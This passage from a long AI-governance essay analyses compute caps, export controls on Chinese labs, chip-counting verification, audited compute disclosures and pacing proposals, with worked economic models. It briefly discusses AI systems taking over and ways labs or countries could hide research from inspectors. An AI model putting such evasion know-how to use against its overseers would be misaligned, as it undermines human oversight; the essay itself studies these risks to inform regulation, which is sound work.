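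All such figures are uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's computing power, and its researchers think Chinese owners publish less than they used to because announcements had led to American sanctions. Chinese officials have also contributed to the shortage by discouraging companies from buying certain chips that Washington allows.

### Getting more from each chip

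DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks. The company put the cost at $5.6 million, which leaves out research, earlier experiments and staff.

One reason for the low cost is a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. In V3, most layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The saving is smaller than the ratio of those numbers, because an ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would be better than V3. In a fairer comparison, DeepSeek found that an early mixture-of-experts model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model, with about 40 percent of the computation.

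A second technique saves memory. A model generates each new token using two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it stores for every earlier token. In a long conversation, these lists fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's V2 model, from May 2024, compresses each token's two lists into one much shorter list, which cut the memory needed for them by 93 percent compared with the company's previous large model. Together with mixture of experts, this let V2 generate text up to 5.8 times as fast as that model, and V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train.

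Neither idea is specific to restricted chips, but other parts of V3's design are. Because the H800 has slow links, DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, overlapped communication with calculation, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for handling traffic. This work is the clearest sign that the controls affected DeepSeek's engineering, because a lab with H100s would have had much less reason to do it.

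### American answers, rented chips and Huawei

Chinese labs have also trained their models on the output of American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several labs of breaching the companies' terms by collecting answers from their models on a large scale and using them for training. DeepSeek has said it did not do this deliberately, but that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much compute this saved.

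Renting computing power abroad was legal, and it seems to have mattered, since the government decided to restrict it. Intermediaries have also brought some chips into China illegally. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Amodei argues that smuggling can supply tens of thousands of chips but not millions, because a $100 billion trade would be hard to hide.

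Domestic chips have helped less with training. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, about as many as Elon Musk's company xAI had in a single American cluster. Huawei's chips were also less powerful. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on them, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model.

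### Did the controls cause the efficiency gains?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. It cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those hit by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But those companies make chips and don't train models, and higher research spending doesn't show that they caught up.

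Amodei disagrees that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He says the American models he compares with DeepSeek-V3 were developed about a year before he wrote, and he judges that they could have matched V3's quality with about half the compute. V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as they did. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so DeepSeek was on trend at best. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter controls, but others can check much of the arithmetic.

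Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.7 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^24 for V3, which supports the factor of eight. The claim that V3 was worse has less support, because a March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of both 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130 and 134.1). Without Amodei's deduction for quality, DeepSeek would have been about twice as efficient as the trend, or somewhat less given the later date of that version.

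A twofold difference is small compared with the ordinary differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. One very efficient lab could therefore emerge in China even without export controls.

Comparing several models from each side is a better test. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for 2025.

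| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | DeepSeek (China) | March | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | April | 2.2 × 10^24 | 132.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
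| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |

Alibaba's model scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the same compute, though the margins of error overlap. Grok 3 scored two points higher than DeepSeek-V3 but used about 100 times as much compute, as one might expect from a lab with plenty of chips. The table omits most of the leading American models because their developers keep training compute secret. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that labs with plenty of chips also work hard on efficiency. Google researchers were publishing mixture-of-experts language models years before the first export controls.

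In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) count Chinese and American research papers on saving compute and memory, and find that China's number rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls. However, they compare numbers of papers, not shares, and they report that China's AI research grew much faster overall. If Chinese researchers went from 100 papers to 300 on every topic and Americans from 100 to 200, China would gain 100 efficiency papers relative to America without either country changing its emphasis.

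The study also measured how often programmers copied software projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 a week per project among Chinese programmers and by 0.012 among Americans. But the study inferred nationality from the time of day and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, those 18 include the whole European working day. DeepSeek's release of V3 within five weeks of the last announcement could also have caused a burst of copying by itself.

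DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. This is good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek, though it might have cared just as much about efficiency with more chips, since halving the compute for a model is valuable to a lab of any size. Liang also estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were worse. His estimate suggests that some of the later efficiency gains came from catching up with foreign labs. The controls probably caused the work on slow chip links, and they may have made efficiency a higher priority, but the evidence doesn't establish a large effect.

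### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind.

| Source and test | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, nine benchmarks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
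| AISI, 70 cybersecurity tests, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |

The last row is an indirect measure because it covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Clark (2026) reports the AISI result in *Import AI 465* and notes that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

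Chinese labs' lag behind American labs has shrunk more in months than in capability. At the end of 2025, the best American model was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's index. In 2026, closed models have led open ones by 8 points on average. American labs now gain that many points faster, so the same lead amounts to fewer months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compared well with American models on text answers but was much weaker at hacking. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of text answers and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never reached the most serious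 level of break-in on 41 software flaws, while those models did so on about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on other models' answers may explain this.

Rough calculations suggest that other inputs have made up for at most part of the missing compute. If training compute and efficiency together improve 13-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, a lab with equally good methods but 3.5 times less compute should be about six months behind. That is close to the measured gap, which suggests that Chinese labs have matched American methods but not surpassed them. Comparing individual models gives a more favorable result. Leading Chinese models in 2025 used about a fourteenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, which would put them a year behind, but the average gap was seven months. On that estimate, other inputs made up for a roughly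 threefold shortage of compute.

Neither figure measures σ, because the calculation assumes that the inputs multiply. Chinese labs also made up some of the difference by learning from American labs' published methods and their models' answers. If a cap bound every lab, there would be no uncapped rival to learn from.

By DeepSeek's own account, better methods did not fully make up for having less compute. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, the company said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with fewer operations, and that it planned to fix this by using more compute.

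## Would competition move to inputs that are harder to observe?

Regulators tend to cap what they can count, as the SALT I negotiators did when they limited missile silos. Any effort a cap displaces is therefore likely to move to inputs that regulators and rivals find harder to observe. Chips are among the easiest of a lab's inputs to count, yet outsiders still disagree about how many DeepSeek has.

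### What an outsider can see

| Input | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip sales, buildings, power supply | Smuggled chips, some rented capacity |
| Large training runs | Thousands of linked chips busy for weeks | The exact number of operations |
| Experiments | At most, the total computing power available | Which jobs are experiments, and their results |
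| Purchased data | Contracts, suppliers' revenue | Quality, and data the lab makes itself |
| Hires | Job changes, total payroll | What each person works on |
| Algorithmic ideas | Published papers, the abilities of released models | Almost everything else |

A large training run is the easiest to verify of the activities that improve a model. It may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), and a handful of factories make nearly all of them. An inspector who knows how many chips a lab used, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the maximum number of operations without reading any code. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. Labs know how much compute they used for each model and could publish the figure immediately, as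 Ritchie (2026) urges in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

An algorithmic insight may be a few lines of code, or something a researcher remembers. Nobody can prove that a lab doesn't have one. Outsiders usually see signs of one only when a model performs better than its training compute would suggest, and even then the cause may be better data.

Hiring is easier to track, but it reveals less as AI systems take over research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to publish information about this automation.

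Regulators could also measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Both better algorithms and more compute lower perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome such a limit but warn that labs could game it. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses advances outside pretraining.

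### When a rule covers only the measurable task

Teachers whose school pays them for their pupils' test scores may do less to teach curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to show how incentives for one task affect the others.

In their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. If that measurement is accurate, the best payment for each unit of the measured task is

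α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how quickly the second, unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how quickly it gets harder as the agent does more of the first, measured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose a unit of either task is worth 10 to the employer, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the unmeasured task. The employer should then pay 5 per unit of measured work. If each unit displaces a whole unit of the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage.

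The same formula can describe a regulator who wants less of both activities, although Holmstrom and Milgrom don't apply it that way. Suppose training and hidden research each cause 10 of harm per unit, and a lab adds half a unit of hidden research for every unit of training it gives up. The best tax on training is then 5 per unit, because the extra research cancels half the benefit of reducing training.

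The result holds only if effort on one task makes the other harder, so that C₁₂ is positive. If C₁₂ is zero, a limit on one task leaves effort on the other unchanged. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a limit on one reduces effort on both. In most of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent has a single pool of attention, so time spent on one task always makes the others harder.

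Like the fixed budgets discussed earlier, that assumption fits a lab's existing chips and engineers better than its money. The model also includes no rival labs. How far a lab would shift its effort therefore still depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between training and research.

In the model, labs would move to algorithmic research because the rule leaves it uncapped, not because it is hard to observe. A lab would also have reason to prefer hidden inputs if it expected the regulator to cap any substitute the regulator can observe, as the FIA did with simulation.

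### Racing against a hidden rival

According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), AI research has become much more secretive, so people who rely on public information probably misjudge the state of the race. In the games it describes, players often stole models or algorithmic secrets, and the victims frequently didn't find out until near the end of the game.

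Overestimating a rival can make a contestant spend more or less. In the raffle with a prize of 100, the best reply to a rival who spends y is √(100y) − y. A leader whose weak rival spends 4 should spend 16, but will spend 24 if it wrongly believes the rival spends 16. A contestant whose equal rival spends 25 will cut its own spending from 25 to 21 if it believes the rival spends 49. Overestimating a rival therefore raises a lab's spending mainly when the lab is far ahead.

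Secrecy can even slow a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams can move faster by taking less care over safety. In the model, the danger can increase as teams learn more about capabilities.

A two-team version shows why. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. Each team also chooses its safety level, between 0 and 1, and the team whose capability minus safety is higher wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level, and each team cares only about winning without a disaster. The risks below come from a new calculation.

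| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 67% |
| Both capabilities | The stronger team chooses a level equal to its lead | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's gains nothing by raising its safety level from 0.5 to 0.51, because its chance of winning falls by as much as its chance of avoiding disaster rises. When both capabilities are known, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and the average lead is one third. In this example, however, hiding a team's capability from its rival makes no difference if the team itself knows it. Real labs test their own models, so the middle row describes them better than the first.

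Secrecy does more harm when rivals are trying to hold back together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed from a full pause to a race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if either firm's capability gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that ends all their profits. When the risk is high enough, firms that care only about profit restrain themselves without a regulator. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable.

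Restraint holds partly because each firm can see when the other speeds up and can respond. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Suppose safety advances at a quarter of the firms' top speed. A firm that races unseen for four months while its rival keeps pace with safety gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model creates no profit or risk until its release, so their analysis doesn't cover a lab that uses an unreleased model for its own research.

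*Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that can't reliably tell whether a rival has stopped. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. The race then becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers what rival governments could check about each other. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in known data centres immediately, if governments let them in. Checking that nobody is using those chips for a large training run is harder. One method is for each data centre to keep a register of its jobs and let inspectors rerun some of them. The operator would then have to show that the remaining chip time was too short for a forbidden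 run.

That could be demanding. A modern AI chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 such chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. Inspectors would have to account for at least 92 percent of that time to rule out a run of 10^26 operations, and more than 99.9 percent to rule out one of 10^24.

Another method limits the connections between chips. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a running model's text, but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Most of the methods they review would take years to develop, and better ways of spreading a run across many sites would make all of them harder to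 apply.

Interviews and whistleblower protections need no new hardware, and they can cover research as well as chips. Barnett adds that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. This check would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Audited disclosures

Even a perfect count of a lab's chips doesn't show how many of them do research. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that AI companies log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long, and with what code, data or model. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a made-up company:

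| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including training and experiments | 64% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Other service to customers | 19% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI development needs verified records of how companies use their compute. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using any other chips. Without the second check, a company could use hidden chips to break almost any rule, including rules that don't refer to compute. Lifland reports medium confidence in these arguments.

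Dean and Larsen are "not very confident in any given detail" of their plan. They consider the basic version too weak to withstand a company that wants to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Their main worries include work done on outside computers and capabilities research that a company labels as something else. Executives might also lie, or their staff might deceive them.

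The labels are a weak point because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Formula One has had similar trouble with categories; most of the errors in Red Bull's 2021 accounts concerned exemptions.

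An error of 6 percent would matter little to an auditor checking whether research took 64 or 20 percent of a company's compute. But in the example with 100,000 chips, 6 percent of a year's compute is about 7.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for a very large training run. In practice, much of the error might be spread over small jobs that couldn't be combined into one run.

### How monitoring thresholds wear away

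Regulators can't inspect every computer, so they would probably ignore small groups of chips. Better algorithms make that exemption more dangerous each year. The compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. At the chip speed used above, about 7,900 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year. The table shows how many chips would be enough for the same capability in later years.

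| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2,600 | 880 | 290 |
| 10-fold | 790 | 79 | 8 |
| 60-fold | 130 | 2 | Less than 1 |

A rule that exempted clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would no longer cover this run after about two years if progress were threefold a year, or after less than one year if it were tenfold. Faster chips would shorten these times. The times could be longer if some of the most important methods save much less compute in small runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

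Barnett expects that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would have to restrict research as well as training. He concedes that other countries would find such restrictions hard to verify.

Growth in computing power is a separate problem because it shortens the time a country needs to catch up, even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but keep adding chips. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same throughout the pause, so observers can't tell from it that the catch-up time is shrinking.

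Inspectors therefore have less and less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other catches it in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 32 percent. If inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month and have w months to act, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w, and halving the time available doubles the required rate.

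Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and won't pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, the agreement becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the price extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. The payoffs are invented, so only the direction of the effect is informative. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspections can reveal information that makes a country less secure, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman emphasise in work on arms control.

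### Does hidden research need visible chips?

A lab that shifts effort to algorithms still has to test them, and most tests run on chips that inspectors can count. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments apparently used most of the research compute, so a regulator who monitored all research compute would see far more of the competition than one who monitored only the final training runs. Ideas that show their value only at large scale would be especially hard to develop without inspectors noticing.

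The evidence on individual discoveries is less reassuring, because researchers could have developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue with only eight H100 chips. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is less than 0.01 percent of the total, far below any plausible audit error. Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for a company's totals but could leave out some of its most valuable ideas.

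A typical innovation may take 10^24 operations by 2028, which is 29,000 chip-days, and a 6 percent error at the same company would then hide about 75 such projects a year. The true number might be much lower, because the catalogue probably understates how much compute the research takes.

Monitoring all compute could therefore reveal a large shift from training to experiments, and it would make it hard for a lab to hide a big research programme. It couldn't reveal which ideas the lab had found. Automating research would bring more of the work into the compute records, because AI researchers run on chips. But Barnett points out that once a lab has trained a model that can do research, it could run the model on a single cluster of only a few chips.

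## Which limits leave the least room for substitution?

In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI, meaning to control how fast it advances. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice and that many possible mechanisms are flawed. The main proposals limit different inputs, so each leaves labs different ways to keep advancing.

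### A cap on single training runs

A cap on the size of any one training run is the easiest limit to check, but it leaves most of a lab's research compute unrestricted. Calero therefore objects, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, that such a cap doesn't directly control the speed of algorithmic progress. Calero partly answers this objection by arguing that some methods work only at large scale. For example, no amount of experimenting would have produced a useful reasoning model at the size of GPT-2.

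A second objection is that progress held back by a cap can happen rapidly once the cap ends. Suppose the largest training run a lab can afford grows fourfold a year, and a cap holds runs at a fixed size for two years. When the cap ends, the lab can immediately train with 16 times as much compute. Researchers call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a rapid catch-up: somebody suddenly reverses or evades the policy, and progress can return to roughly where it would have been. A regulator can avoid the first by raising the cap gradually. Calero makes a similar point about the six-month pause on large training runs that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The pause would have gained time early on, but little or none later, when researchers would know more about the dangers.

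### A cap on research compute

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's compute used to make its models more capable. Their cap covers training, experiments, generating and filtering data, and running AI systems that help with any of these. At the made-up company in the previous section, this work would fall from 66 to 20 percent of compute, and the share that serves customers would rise from about a fifth to a half.

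Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use that time to agree on something longer-lasting.

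Dean and Larsen published the proposal with the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress combines training compute with better software. Software improves faster when a lab runs more experiments or has more human and AI researchers, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. During an intelligence explosion, experiments are the main bottleneck. In simulations of this model, a tenfold cut in all research compute slows progress about sixfold, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8.

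A slowdown that large might seem to imply a delay of many years. But Dean and Larsen's cap is a percentage, so the permitted amount of research compute grows with the company. A separate calculation, using an equation from Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much this matters. In Gan's model, capability F improves at the rate

φ(F) · (xK)^ε,

where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share it uses for capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. The exponent ε is how strongly research speed responds to compute.

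Gan assumes that K doubles every six months. Cutting x from 66 to 15 percent divides research compute by 4.4, returning it to its level about 13 months earlier. The delay can't exceed 13 months, however far away the intelligence explosion is. If ε is one half, the delay is about 8 months for a milestone that was a year away and 10 months for one that was two years away. Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year is therefore plausible, though near the top of what this simpler model allows.

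*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines a slowdown in compute growth instead. In its model, halving compute growth also halves the rate at which the length of tasks AI can complete grows. But the model assumes algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

One of the two main ways a lab can make up for research compute lost to a percentage cap is to buy more chips. Under a 15 percent cap, it must have a use for the other 85 percent of them, so each extra unit of research compute requires about 5.7 units for customers or other permitted work. How much this requirement restrains the lab depends on how profitable that work is.

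The lab can also hire more researchers. If researchers and compute have equal weight, offsetting a 4.4-fold cut in compute takes 2.1 times as many researchers when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. It takes 4.4 times as many if σ is 1, and no number is enough if σ is 0.5. The cap also counts the compute used by AI systems that do research, so most of the extra researchers would have to be people, who are scarce.

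### Separating safety research from capability research

Much research advances both safety and capabilities, so a lab could label capability work as safety research. Dean and Larsen propose counting anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work. This closes the loophole but also restricts some useful safety work. In their illustration, however, the share of compute for research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent.

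The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a different solution, in which companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to make its models more capable would therefore pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, which gives it little reason to try.

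Publishing safety research could also make it less relevant to a company's real models, because the company might keep its best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it only if the research proved useful without speeding up capabilities much. In its modelling, it assumes that the full 25 percent would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute used on them directly.

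The minimum for customers also needs protection, because an outside firm could use a company's model to produce training data and sell the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do.

### Waiting before a new model does research

A waiting period limits only how soon AI can help with AI research. Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

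Lifland reports median delays from the AI Futures Project's model for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
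| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But a delay can grow longer than the wait, because each late model makes the next one later. Suppose that building a new model takes 8 months of research at today's speed, and that each new model doubles the speed. Without a rule, the first five models take 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months, or 15.5 in total. With a two-month wait before researchers can use each new model, they take 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 months, or 19 in total. The fifth model therefore arrives 3.5 months late, which is longer than the two-month wait.

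Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and would rather stop development. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but thinks the trial would give Anthropic practice and would have a real effect if the company kept to it throughout an intelligence explosion.

Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If it covered only significantly more capable models, a company might avoid it by upgrading in small steps. Auditors would also have to tell when a model is helping with AI research rather than doing something else, such as safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this, and suggests a lag of about nine months.

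In the project's modelling, such a lag slows progress less than the project's compute minimums do at first, but more later, when AI does more of the research. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much can therefore accept the rule and expect little slowdown from it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research compute about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect in the long term.

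### Restricting research as well as training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for a halt led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a fairly capable model from 2025, took about five times the 10^24 limit.

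The agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. People could still use existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. The first is the steady algorithmic progress described earlier, which they estimate at threefold a year. The second is that some advances come suddenly, such as the Transformer, which by one estimate saved as much compute as two years of ordinary progress. The third is that a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

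Steady gains in training efficiency could quickly weaken the agreement's 16-chip limit. At the chip speed used in the previous section, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in just over two months. Eventually, regulators might have to monitor even home computers.

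Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they would keep the ban as narrow as possible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

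Tracking researchers and chips would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, a few people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power much more. The agreement also doesn't restrict inference on existing models. They acknowledge that progress in inference could weaken the agreement if governments wait too long, and that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

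### Taxing compute

Calero combines three restrictions. A hard cap would limit each company's total research compute in a year. A tax would rise steeply as the company approached the cap, and would start at a level of compute high enough to spare small developers. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. This limit would also make cheating harder, because a company can relabel small experiments as customer service more easily than it can disguise a very large run.

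Calero prefers a cap where danger jumps above a certain level, as with catastrophic misuse, and a tax where harm grows gradually. A tax lets the most valuable work continue, but companies become willing to pay more for compute over time, so a fixed tax restrains them less each year. Calero would also let companies earn a higher cap by showing they could manage faster progress safely. If AI began to replace many workers, Calero would add a tax on using the most capable models.

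In the contest model, a tax on one input shifts spending in the same direction as a cap. Suppose two equal labs each spend 12.5 on compute and 12.5 on other inputs, and a tax doubles the price of compute. Each lab's spending on other inputs rises to 16.7 if σ is 2, stays at 12.5 if σ is 1, and falls to 10.4 if σ is 0.5. As in the earlier example with a single activity, each lab still spends 25 in total, including the tax.

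A higher price could also make AI less safe if labs responded by cutting safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study labs that divide their compute between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s are

p = B · X_p^β and s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the compute each receives. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. As in the raffle, a lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The chance that a lab doesn't cause a disaster is s/(1 + s).

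Jensen and colleagues find that when labs are identical, a higher price of compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax leads labs to halve the compute they use for both safety and capability research. If θ is 1.5, s rises by 19 percent because less capable systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, s falls by 16 percent. A regulator could exempt safety research from the tax, but would then have to distinguish it from capability research again.

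The results from Jensen and colleagues also bear on limits that affect only the largest companies. Calero warns that such limits let smaller rivals catch up. In Jensen and colleagues' model, when θ is high, bringing labs closer together encourages them to cut corners on safety. A large enough subsidy to one lab has the opposite effect, because that lab can win easily and still spend heavily on safety, but a small subsidy can make safety worse. Compute is the only input in the model, so it can't show whether labs would turn to better algorithms or hire more people.

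### Limiting capability or risk

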